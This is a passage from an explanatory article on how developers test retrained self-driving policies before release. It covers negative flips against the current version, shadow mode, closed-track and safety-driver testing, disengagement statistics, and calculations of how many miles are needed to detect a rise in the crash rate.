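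Defining the groups before seeing the results also helps. If somebody notices afterwards that the candidate fails mostly at dusk, the engineers can generate new dusk scenarios and check whether the pattern holds.

### Weighing failures by severity

A plain count treats a clipped cone and a struck pedestrian alike. Suppose the engineers sort the same fixes and flips by severity:

| Severity | Fixed | Newly failed |
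|---|---|---|
| Broken rule or comfort limit, no contact | 130 | 66 |
| Minor contact | 45 | 40 |
| Serious injury likely | 5 | 14 |

The candidate is better in the first two rows and worse in the third. With weights of 1, 2 and 5 for the three rows, the fixes total 245 and the new failures 216, so the candidate is better overall. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the totals are 1,080 and 1,866, so it is worse overall. No calculation can settle which weights are right, so developers should choose them before they see the results. They also have to decide which row a near miss belongs in. If engineers looked only at simulated injuries, a car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone would fall into the mildest row.

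Serious failures are also the rarest, so the evidence about them is the weakest. If two versions were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would still occur about 6 per cent of the time under the exact test. *MOVER* (2026), which compares versions of a driving planner, reports 29 collisions for one version and 18 for another on matched recorded data. A gap that large would arise by chance 14 per cent of the time, and this figure overstates the evidence because the calculation treats overlapping moments from the same scene as independent.

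### Differences between training runs

Some of the 120 negative flips might have appeared without new training data. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2 per cent with no improvement in accuracy.

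Driving policies vary between training runs too. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained one model 12 times and found that its success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42 per cent. The average scores of more recent models can vary much less. The score of the planner in *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points over three training runs on NAVSIM, the benchmark built on recorded data. But runs with similar averages can still fail in different places. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two training runs of the same method had different outcomes in 4 to 13 of the 56 closed-loop scenarios.

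Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of flips with the number that a change of random seed produces by itself. If retraining the current version on its old data with a new seed flips 100 scenarios in 10,000, the candidate's 120 flips are weak evidence that the new recordings did harm.

This comparison helps to find the cause of the flips, but they matter whatever their cause, because the fleet receives one particular set of weights. If those weights make a car pass a stopped school bus, the danger to children is the same whether the cause was a bad recording or an unlucky seed. Engineers can train the candidate several times. If the bus failures recur in every run, the data or the training method is probably responsible. If they appear in only one, another run may avoid them, although picking runs by their test results has the same drawback as picking among twenty candidates,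 described earlier.

### Training a model to avoid negative flips

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, penalises the new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. It minimises

L = L_task + λ · Σᵢ (α + β · cᵢ) · D(newᵢ, oldᵢ)

where L_task is the ordinary training error, cᵢ is 1 if the old model got example i right and 0 otherwise, and D measures the distance between the two models' outputs. With their preferred settings, α = 1 and β = 5, a departure costs six times as much on an example that the old model got right.

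The table shows the effect of this in three kinds of update. The fixes are calculated from the published rates by adding the negative flips to the fall in the error rate.

| Update | Training | New error rate | Negative flips | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained | Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| | Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
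| | Focal distillation | 26.5% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Larger network, more data | Ordinary | 23.8% | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| | Focal distillation | 27.9% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Yan and colleagues describe the drawback as a slight increase in the error rate, which is fair for the first two updates. In the third, the method avoided negative flips on 1.1 per cent of the images but lost fixes on 4.9 per cent, and about a third of the improvement disappeared. Keeping a model close to its predecessor makes it harder to correct the predecessor's mistakes.

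Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks reduced flips further, to 1.7 per cent for the retrained network, without raising the error rate. But it took 16 times the computation, which is impractical in a car. *ELODI* (2022) tries to get the same benefit from a single network. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other work that keeps the old model running and chooses between the two models' outputs for each input. A car would then have to carry both policies and a method for choosing between them, which would itself need testing.

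This research continues, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), but much of it still concerns classifiers, where each input has one right answer. For driving, Li and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Zhong Cao and others that requires new data never to degrade the policy. Their experiments suggest that replay, which mixes old scenes into the training, can also reduce flips. Of the 48 scenarios that Diffusion Planner passed before the updates, it failed 28 afterward with an ordinary adapter but only one with replay. PlanTF benefited much less, failing 12 with the ordinary adapter and 9 with replay.

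Results for robot arms are mixed too. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but no longer behaved consistently on simple check examples it had handled before. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about such models. A developer still has to test each candidate, because a good training score doesn't rule out failures on cases the current version handles correctly.

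### Changes that don't fail a test

A candidate can drive worse without failing a test, as in the earlier school-bus example, where it braked later and harder and kept only a third of the current version's margin. Engineers can find such changes across the whole suite by running both versions in every scenario, recording measurements such as when the car starts braking, how hard it brakes, and how close it comes to anyone, and subtracting one version's values from the other's. They should look at the whole spread of differences, because an average can hide cases where the candidate does worse. If the candidate passes half the cyclists a foot farther away and the other half a foot closer, the average difference is zero even though half the cyclists are worse off.

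Often nobody can say exactly what the right braking point was. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, avoid this problem by testing how the driving changes when the scene changes. One rule might be that adding a pedestrian near the road should not make the car go faster. Their method, CoCoMagic, searches for combinations of a scene and an alteration in which one version breaks such a rule much more badly than the other. It starts from scenes based on real driving data and penalises new scenes that differ too much from the starting ones. A second algorithm then summarises the findings as if-then rules about the conditions in which the versions differ, which engineers can use to start looking for the cause.

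In its developers' tests on Interfuser in CARLA, CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe differences than simpler searches did. The search targets extreme differences, so the number it finds doesn't indicate how often they would occur on the road.

### Stopping a comparison early

If one version is much better, engineers may not need all the planned runs to find out. But they can't repeat an ordinary significance test as results arrive and stop at the first significant result, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced tests at the 5 per cent level raise the overall chance of a false alarm to about 19 per cent.

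Sequential tests allow for the repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE, which keeps a running measure of the evidence that the new policy is better. The measure X starts at 1, and after each pair of runs it changes to

X · [1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)]

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ determines how strongly each result counts. If the new policy is no better on average, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. Engineers can therefore look after every pair and stop when it gets there.

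In the invented suite, with ξ = 0.2, every fix multiplies X by 1.2 and every negative flip multiplies it by 0.8. If fixes and flips arrived at a steady pace, X would pass 20 after about 5,000 of the 10,000 scenarios. For these numbers, 0.2 is the best value of ξ, but N-SCORE has to estimate ξ from the results as they come in, so it would probably need more runs.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded trials of robot arms. It would have needed 598 of the 2,000 runs in a fixed plan for five simulated tasks, or 70 per cent fewer. On real robots it would have needed 286 of 500, or 43 per cent fewer. Much of the reduction came from giving partial credit for incomplete tasks. STEP, an earlier sequential test that uses only success or failure, would have needed 1,280 simulated runs and 376 real ones.

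Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that STEP needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than older sequential methods. When one towel-folding policy succeeded in 92 per cent of trials and another in 56 per cent, 19 of the 50 trials planned for each were enough to show which was better. For policies that succeeded in 76 and 68 per cent of 100 trials, the comparison was inconclusive.

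A developer with many candidates also has to divide the 5 per cent error allowance among all the pairs being compared. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, so an equal division leaves each pair about 0.026 per cent, and meeting that limit takes a great many trials. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) wait until a pair has a clear winner, then pass its share of the allowance to the undecided pairs. They report up to 50 per cent fewer trials on real robots than with earlier rigorous methods.

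N-SCORE and STEP assume that each trial is an independent draw from the same range of situations. Their guarantees don't apply if engineers first run the scenarios most likely to fail, as in the previous section on test order. And a sequential test shows only whether the candidate is better on average. If the engineers stopped at 5,000 scenarios, they would have run about half of the bus scenarios and seen about six of the 12 new failures. Stopping early can save a lot of work when choosing between candidates, but it's a bad way to look for regressions in the candidate a developer wants to release.

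### Sorting the differences

Somebody then has to go through the new failures. In the invented example, the result might look like this:

| Finding | Negative flips | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly passes when repeated | 25 | Compare both versions' failure rates over many runs |
| The scenario no longer creates the intended conflict | 15 | Repair the scenario and rerun both versions |
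| Intended change, such as waiting longer for a pedestrian and exceeding a time limit | 38 | Check that the new behaviour is safe and review the limit |
| Harmless, such as stopping two inches past a mark in an empty car park | 22 | Record it and watch for a trend |
| Blocking, including the 12 school-bus failures | 20 | Correct the candidate and test it again |

The engineers who trained the candidate know best what they meant to change, so it makes sense for them to propose a category for each flip. But they also have the strongest motive to call a failure intended. One safeguard is to have them list the expected changes before the tests run. If "waits longer at crosswalks" is on the list, a late start is plausibly intended. Otherwise, they have to explain the late start as they would any other surprise.

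A safety reviewer from outside the team should confirm which cases are classed as intended or harmless and have the final say on which failures block the update. The reviewer should also approve any change to a pass criterion, and the team must then test both versions under the new criterion. Otherwise, the easiest way for the team to remove a negative flip would be to relax the test.

A team can decide before testing that some failures won't block an update. *Progression, Regression, and Modular Testing* (2020), a post by Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, separates tests into two suites. Regression tests cover what the system can already do and run on every code change. Progression tests cover what it can't do yet, and failing them doesn't block a change. This keeps known weaknesses from holding up every update, but it doesn't settle what to do when a retrained policy fails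 a few regression tests.

### Can fixes outweigh new failures?

Under one strict rule, any confirmed new failure blocks the release. The main argument for this rule is that fixes and new failures affect different people. A cyclist whom the candidate hits does not benefit from the 180 scenarios it now handles better. Drivers of supervised cars also learn where they can rely on the system, and a negative flip occurs where they had reason to rely on it. Small losses can also add up if each release loses a few of the previous one's abilities.

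The totals are also a weak basis for accepting new failures in exchange for fixes, because a suite doesn't contain situations in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose the invented fleet, which drives 4.2 million miles a week, encounters a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles. If the 200 scenarios resemble those encounters, a 6 per cent failure rate means about 50 new violations a week. The 180 fixes might concern situations the fleet encounters twice a year.

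The first objection to the strict rule is that useful updates may be unable to meet it. Yan and colleagues note that copying the old model trivially gives a negative flip rate of zero, but a copy fixes nothing. If retraining on the same data flips cases, a rule against all flips could block nearly every update and leave the 180 old failures uncorrected in vehicles on the road. People get hurt in those failures too, and they have as strong a claim to protection as anyone the update would harm.

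The strict rule also gives developers who want their releases approved a reason to keep the test suite small, because a smaller suite is less likely to reveal new failures. For example, a candidate with one new failure per 10,000 situations has a 90 per cent chance of showing none in a suite of 1,000 scenarios, but only a 37 per cent chance in a suite of 10,000.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes earlier work that constrains the negative flip rate during training, either to zero or to at most a set constant. A developer can combine the two limits by allowing no confirmed new failures in groups where the law is clear or serious injury is likely, and a small, fixed rate elsewhere. The developer should apply that rate to each group and measure it against a fixed older release as well as the current version, so that the allowance doesn't reset with every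 update.

Under such a rule, the candidate in the example can't be released, however many cases it fixes, because it drives past school buses. The harmless flips could be accepted if they stay within the allowance. The developer would have to correct the bus failures and run the whole comparison again, since the correction is also an update and may cause new flips elsewhere.

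## Testing the candidate in shadow mode, on tracks and with supervising drivers

Up to this point, all the evidence for a candidate comes from recordings and simulators. Engineers next run it in real cars, usually in shadow mode first, then on a closed track, and finally on public roads with a person ready to take over.

### How shadow mode works

In shadow mode, a car runs the candidate on live sensor data while a person or the current version drives:

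1. The sensors feed the candidate the same data that the current version receives.
2. The candidate plans a path. The car logs the plan but doesn't send it to the steering or brakes.
3. Onboard software compares the plan with what the driver did, or with the current version's plan.
4. If the two differ by more than a set limit, the car saves a clip and uploads it, as it does for the triggers described earlier.
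5. Engineers review the clips. At Tesla, wrong predictions become new tests and similar examples go into the training data, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

In shadow mode the candidate doesn't control the car, so a bad plan puts nobody at risk. The candidate also receives real sensor data from roads that may not be in the test suite. Shadow mode can also show whether the candidate runs too slowly on the car's own computer. But that computer has to run two policies at once, and if it runs the candidate less often to save capacity, the test differs slightly from how the eventual release will run.

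Shadow mode works best for predictions that can be checked within a few seconds. If a network predicts that the car to the right is about to move into the lane ahead, software can check three seconds later whether it did. Software can't check a driving plan this way, because the car doesn't carry out the plan.

### A lane change that never happened

In a hypothetical case, a driver doing 55 mph comes up behind a lorry doing 45. Another car is doing 65 in the left lane, 80 feet back. The candidate, in shadow mode, plans to move left, but the driver stays in the lane and slows down behind the lorry.

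If the candidate had pulled out at 55 mph, the car behind would have had about five and a half seconds to slow down before reaching it. Whether the lane change would have been safe depends largely on how that car's driver would have responded. In the recording she had no reason to respond, so she drove past at 65 mph.

In shadow mode the candidate does not control the vehicle. If it plans a lane change around a lorry, the cameras still show the lorry ahead a tenth of a second later, and the candidate plans the same lane change again. After three seconds the log contains 30 plans to start a lane change, but it does not show how the lane change would have ended, because the vehicle never made it. Engineers can load the moment when the candidate's plan first differed from the vehicle's actual driving into a simulator and let the candidate drive from there, but the result then depends on the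 simulator's model of other drivers.

Agreement between the candidate and the driver can also mislead. Many policies receive the car's own speed as an input. Once the driver starts braking for a hazard, the speed falls, and the candidate may plan to brake because the car is slowing rather than because it detected the hazard. It might not have braked at all if it had been controlling the car.

### Who was right?

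A disagreement between two plans doesn't show which was better. Both may be fine, as when one passes a parked van with three feet to spare and the other with four.

In the invented fleet of 3,000 cars, one disagreement every 20 miles would produce 30,000 clips a day. Suppose the engineers' school-bus correction failed, and the candidate would still commit the 50 or so violations a week estimated earlier. About seven of each day's clips would then involve one of these violations. If reviewers watched 500 clips chosen at random, they would have an 11 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the seven. Reviewing every clip that contains a school bus would work much better, but reviewers can search this way only for dangers they have already thought of.

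If the current version has the same fault as the candidate, comparing the two produces no clip. Comparing the candidate with human drivers can catch the fault, though it also produces a clip whenever a person speeds or cuts a corner.

### What Tesla has documented about shadow mode

Tesla has promoted shadow mode since 2016. In October of that year, Elon Musk said the company would use it to record when its system might have avoided or caused an accident. He hoped a statistically significant amount of such data would one day impress regulators.

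Tesla described its 2017 testing in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International. It wrote that it ran features in the background of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and compared them with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and with how people drive. Musk said in 2019 that the network monitors continuously, with Autopilot on or off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019).

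CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) comes closest to documenting a release decision. It reports that Tesla ran its prediction of other cars' lane changes in shadow mode and switched the feature on once the team felt confident. The article gives no error rate that the network had to reach.

TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes a later use in more detail. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's AI chief, said that the company compared a new network's output with the old network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. Engineers corrected the data and retrained the network over seven rounds. The network estimated the positions and speeds of objects, so radar could check its output independently, which it couldn't do for a driving plan.

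These accounts describe shadow mode as a way to collect data and improve models, and in one account as a step before switching on a feature. They don't establish that a candidate policy has to meet a fixed standard in shadow mode before Tesla releases it. Tesla's more recent public argument relies on miles driven with the system in control. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, made that argument to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026) and didn't mention shadow mode.

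### Shadow mode elsewhere

*Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), an interview study, describes a similar arrangement in which a new system receives all the sensor data and reacts in the background. One interviewee proposed comparing its decisions with those of the function in control. In both cases, the main aim was to find difficult scenarios for later testing.

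Academic researchers call the method silent testing, and some want to use it for safety validation itself. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), a doctoral thesis from TU Darmstadt, proposes this because critics doubt the credibility of both road tests and simulation. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) uses silent testing to look for unsafe scenarios that nobody had anticipated. Researchers have tried the method on a lane-marking detector and on whole driving systems in urban and highway scenarios, according to the project page *Verification and validation*. Lane markings suit it because their position doesn't depend on what the car does next, but the lane-change problem arises when a whole driving system is tested.

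### Staged hazards on a closed track

On a track, the candidate controls a real car, and staff can stage a hazard with dummies and repeat it. In November 2024 Tesla published videos of 16 such tests on version 12.5.6.3 of Full Self-Driving. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Shares Behind-the-Scenes Look at internal FSD Testing Scenarios* lists half of them, including a child crossing the road, a child standing in it, a parked car's door opening as the Tesla passes, and a vehicle backing out of a hidden spot. Ashok Elluswamy said events recorded by customers' cars had inspired the tests, and that track testing was one of more than ten validation methods.

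The two outlets that covered the videos disagree about whether Tesla ran the tests before releasing the version. Drive Tesla Canada reports that it did, but Teslarati reports that Tesla had already released the version widely to customers. If Teslarati is right, Tesla could not have used these tests to decide whether to release it.

The videos show successful runs but not how many attempts Tesla made. Even if each hazard took one attempt, 16 passes would be weak evidence of reliability. A version that failed each hazard 10 per cent of the time would still have a 19 per cent chance of passing all 16 (0.9¹⁶).

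A successful run shows that the whole chain can work, from the camera's first image of the dummy to the tyres' grip on the road. This matters after an update because a larger network may take longer to compute. At 45 mph, an extra tenth of a second of delay adds 6.6 feet to the stopping distance, which a simulator that assumes the old delay would leave out.

Engineers can learn more by making a test harder until the car fails. Suppose that a dummy steps out when the car is 100 feet away. A car travelling at speed v that reacts after t seconds and brakes with deceleration a stops in time if

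vt + v²/2a ≤ 100

where v is in feet per second and a in feet per second squared. In an invented trial with braking of 0.8 g, the current version stops in time at up to 41 mph and the candidate at up to 37. Both pass at 30 mph, so a single test at that speed would show no difference. The formula puts their reaction times at about 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, which tells the engineers where to look for the cause. They should repeat the runs near the limit, where the same version may stop in one run and hit the dummy in the next.

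If staff test only dramatic hazards, they learn little about ordinary left turns. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method that samples test cases from a large database of human driving, so that they represent everyday situations as well as rare, dangerous ones. But dummies on a track don't reproduce human behavior such as hesitating, waving the car on or changing course unexpectedly.

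### Safety drivers on public roads

In 2021, after simulation and closed-course tests, cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system drove more than 2.7 million miles in San Francisco. Trained specialists sat behind the wheel and could take over when they felt it was appropriate. Waymo also used these miles to check how realistic its simulations were.

A takeover by the safety driver is called a disengagement. Some happen because the car was about to hit something, others because the driver was uneasy, wanted to let an ambulance through, or had reached the end of a shift. Developers use different rules to decide which ones count against the candidate.

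In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies compiled for European approval, drivers trained by Tesla repeatedly drove fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. An encounter with a junction, crosswalk or other listed feature counted as a failure if the driver had to take over to stay safe or obey the law. Takeovers outside these encounters didn't count.

Tesla reports a pass rate of over 99 per cent and no safety-critical events. Its published counts add up to 2,267 fails in about 233,000 encounters. Because the cars had about ten encounters per kilometre, this pass rate still means about one fail every six miles over the roughly 14,200 miles driven. There may have been fewer separate takeovers, since one takeover might count as a fail for both a junction and its traffic light. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty, so the fail rate per mile doesn't describe ordinary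 driving.

### What would have happened without the takeover?

When a supervising driver takes over, nobody sees what the candidate would have done next, which is the most important result. Engineers can estimate it with the same simulations that turn takeovers into regression tests. They run each simulation many times, varying how the other road users react, and record the share of runs that end in a collision.

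If takeover i leads to a collision in a share pᵢ of the runs, the expected number of collisions without a safety driver is Σ pᵢ. In an invented trial of 50,000 miles, safety drivers take over 200 times. Ten of the takeovers have a collision probability of 30 per cent and the other 190 of 1 per cent, which gives

10 × 0.30 + 190 × 0.01 = 4.9

or about one collision every 10,000 miles. Counting all 200 takeovers as failures would greatly overstate the danger, while counting only the ten obvious ones would leave out more than a third of it. The estimate also depends on the simulator distinguishing a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one, which is hard to verify. And like a takeover trigger, it leaves out mistakes that the driver didn't act on, so engineers should also search the logs for those.

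### Why disengagement rates compare poorly

The average distance between disengagements can make the better of two versions look worse. In the invented example below, the candidate does better in both places but has a much worse overall average.

| | Suburban miles (takeovers) | City-centre miles (takeovers) | Overall miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 9,000 (9) | 1,000 (10) | 526 |
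| Candidate | 5,000 (4) | 5,000 (40) | 227 |

The candidate goes 25 per cent farther between takeovers in each place. Its overall distance between takeovers is shorter only because the engineers did more of its testing in the city centre, as they should if they expect trouble there.

Drivers' behavior also changes. A safety driver may take over early in an unfamiliar version and wait longer once she trusts it, so the disengagement rate can fall while the policy stays the same. Tesla says that disengagement rates have fallen and treats this, together with lower collision rates, as a sign that the system is getting safer and that drivers are more comfortable with it. However, the study it cites for the fall covers driver fatigue and gives no disengagement rates, and drivers' growing comfort could lower the rate by itself.

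Comparisons of disengagements between companies are even less reliable. In its letter about 2017, Tesla reported no autonomous-mode disengagements in California because it had not tested in that mode on the state's public roads. A company can also report fewer disengagements by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the testing more dangerous.

A developer can compare the two versions more fairly by assigning them at random to the same drivers and routes without telling the drivers which one is running. The developer can also decide before the test which takeovers will count.

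### Customers as supervising drivers

Paid safety drivers cover few miles compared with customers. If the developer of the invented fleet had 20 test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, the fault that appears six times a day across the 3,000 customers' cars would appear in the test cars about once every 25 days. Customers also drive in snow, on farm tracks and in towns where no test team goes.

According to Tesla, customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on its newer hardware in North America between January and October 2025. At that rate, they would cover Waymo's 2.7 million test miles in about ten hours, although 63 per cent of their miles were on highways and Waymo's were all in one dense city. In his testimony, Moravy argued that this experience provides the foundation for driverless operation. He put the average distance between major collisions at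 5.1 million miles with the system engaged, compared with a US average of 699,000. But the 5.1 million figure reflects the software and an attentive driver together, so it can't show how often the driver prevented a crash.

Critics object that customers who test the software are untrained. A safety driver has instructions, a shift limit and an employer who reviews the logs, while a customer may be tired or on the way to collect a child. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a critique from about 2016 by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, described a beta test on public roads with little oversight or data collection. In October 2020 Tesla gave a beta version of its city-street driving feature to a small group of owners. Hetzner (2021) reported that by September 2021 Musk was planning a wider release despite pressure from the US safety regulator.

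The owner has agreed to supervise the car, but the cyclist in the next lane hasn't agreed to be part of the test. Cyclists don't consent to learner drivers either, and the public accepts learners because everyone has to learn somewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because a learner's mistakes affect one car, while a bad update puts the same mistake in thousands. Learners also practise under rules that lawmakers set on the public's behalf, so the consent objection is weaker where a public authority has set conditions for the testing and stronger where the developer alone decides.

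The large number of customers' cars is a reason to collect evidence from them, but it doesn't show that a candidate is ready for customers to supervise. Developers can get much of the same variety of driving situations from shadow mode, without giving the candidate control. For what shadow mode can't test, they can use trained drivers before customers.

### How well people supervise

An update can improve the policy without making the car safer if drivers supervise it less closely. If a policy makes e serious errors per mile and the supervisor misses a share m of them, uncorrected errors occur at a rate of e × m per mile. With one error every 100 miles and 1 per cent missed, one goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If an update cuts errors to one every 1,000 miles, but drivers relax and miss 10 per cent, the rate is the same.

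People find it hard to keep watching for rare events. In experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers watching for occasional signals missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Trained safety drivers can also stop paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's safety driver had been looking at her phone.

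Tesla's own data suggest otherwise. On highways, its driver-monitoring system detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and 1.34 in manual driving. In European test cars, people supervising the system checked a mirror, side window or screen before 91.8 per cent of lane changes to the right, compared with 81.4 per cent when they drove themselves. In North America, only 2.5 per cent of the system's lane changes came within seven seconds of an attention warning, but those amounted to 13 million lane changes in two months.

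These figures are encouraging but not conclusive. The data on mirror checks come from Tesla's engineering vehicles, not customers' cars. Customers choose when to switch the system on, so they may use it on easier or shorter drives. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic, weather or time of day. The monitoring system records where drivers look, but a driver can look at the road without noticing that the car is about to pass a stopped school bus.

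A more direct test would have the car make a planned mistake on a closed track and measure how long the supervisor takes to correct it. Developers could run this test with ordinary customers as well as trained drivers, and after an hour of faultless driving as well as in the first five minutes.

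## Calculating how much evidence an update needs

Suppose the candidate drives 100,000 miles on public roads with supervising drivers and never crashes. A version that crashes once every 100,000 miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of doing the same. Engineers therefore have to work out which crash rates a given number of miles can rule out, and whether miles driven by earlier versions count.

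### What a clean record can rule out

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 clean miles, the 95 per cent upper limit is therefore 3 crashes per 100,000 miles, or 30 per million.

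Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the confidence C that n clean miles provide is 1 − Rⁿ, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars would need about 65 weeks to drive that far. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Testing against the human rates for more common events requires less driving. It takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury for the rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash for the rate of 190 reported crashes.

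Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The same fleet would take 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The waiting time does depend on the size of the fleet. At the pace Tesla reported for January to October 2025, its North American cars with newer hardware would cover 275 million supervised miles in about six weeks.

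Updates remain a problem even with a bigger fleet. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same while the miles accumulate, but the developer is about to replace the version that drives them. Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost matching Kalra and Paddock's figure, but those miles were spread across several releases. If the invented fleet received a new version every six weeks, each version would drive about 25 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on a version's death rate, based on its own miles alone, would be about 11 times the human rate.

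### Finding a rise in the crash rate

Engineers deciding on an update often want to know whether the candidate crashes more often than the current version. Suppose the current version is known to have 2 crashes per million miles and the candidate's true rate is 3.

Crash counts scatter by roughly the square root of their expected number. Over n million miles, engineers would expect λ₀n crashes if nothing had changed. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, they should raise the alarm only if the count exceeds that by 1.645 standard deviations. To catch a true rate of λ₁ 80 per cent of the time, the expected count λ₁n has to lie 0.842 of its own standard deviations above the alarm level:

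λ₁n − 0.842√(λ₁n) = λ₀n + 1.645√(λ₀n)

Solving for n gives

n = [(1.645√λ₀ + 0.842√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]² = (2.33 + 1.46)² ≈ 14 million miles

or 3.4 weeks of the whole fleet. Over that distance, engineers would expect about 29 crashes from the current version and 43 from the candidate, with the alarm at 38. The same formula gives the miles for other rises from a rate of 2:

| Candidate's true crashes per million miles | Miles needed | Weeks of the whole fleet | Extra crashes in that time |
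|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 319 million | 76 | 64 |
| 2.5 | 53 million | 12.7 | 27 |
| 3 | 14 million | 3.4 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 million | 1.0 | 8 |

A small rise adds fewer crashes per mile, but it causes more of them before anyone can detect it.

The calculation also assumes that the current version's rate is known exactly. If engineers have to measure that rate at the same time, by running each version on half the fleet, they need about 31 million miles from each, which takes 14.7 weeks. Kalra and Paddock note that the crash rate of human drivers is also uncertain, because it changes over the years and minor crashes often go unreported.

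Twenty test cars driving 200 miles a day each would take about ten years to cover 14 million miles, so a developer can run this comparison only after release, as the update spreads through the fleet. Paired scenario tests find differences with far fewer runs, but they don't measure crashes per mile.

Engineers can also misread the absence of an alarm, because after one week of driving by the whole fleet, the test would still miss a rise from 2 to 3 about 60 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to claim that an update did no harm has to choose the largest rise it would tolerate and then show that the true rise is smaller. If the update is no worse than the current version, showing that its rate is below 3 takes about 16 million miles with the same error rates.

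### Counting warning events instead

Because crashes are so rare, engineers also count more frequent warning events, such as near misses, hard braking and takeovers, which they expect to rise and fall with crashes. Suppose the current version has 200 warning events per million miles, or 100 for every crash. If the candidate raises the rates of both warning events and crashes by half, the number of miles required by the formula falls to only 143,000. The whole fleet drives that far in six hours. The 20 test cars take about five weeks, which is short enough to finish before a release.

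This works only if the same share of warning events ends in a crash, since

crash rate = warning rate × share of warnings that become crashes

The current version has 200 warning events per million miles, and 1% of them become crashes, which gives 2 crashes per million miles. A candidate with 150 warning events per million miles, 2% of which become crashes, has 3. The candidate therefore has 25% fewer warning events but 50% more crashes. This could happen if it failed to detect some hazards that the current version brakes hard for. Warning events can also miss traffic violations. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus produces no warning event unless someone has defined that violation as one.

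The raw number of takeovers is a particularly weak indicator of collision risk. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with trained operators behind the wheel. Simulations of what would have happened without each takeover showed no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. A change in the number of takeovers could therefore come almost entirely from events that would not have led to contact.

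The simulated contacts are more useful. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts over those miles and 29 simulated ones, so including the simulations gave engineers 2.6 times as many events. But in 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, whereas only two of the simulated contacts were rear-end collisions and 14 were angled collisions, such as those between turning vehicles. Operators can often prevent an angled collision by taking over, but they can do little about a driver approaching from behind. If an update had made the cars worse at junctions, most of the evidence would have come from simulated contacts, and so would have depended on Waymo's models of other drivers.

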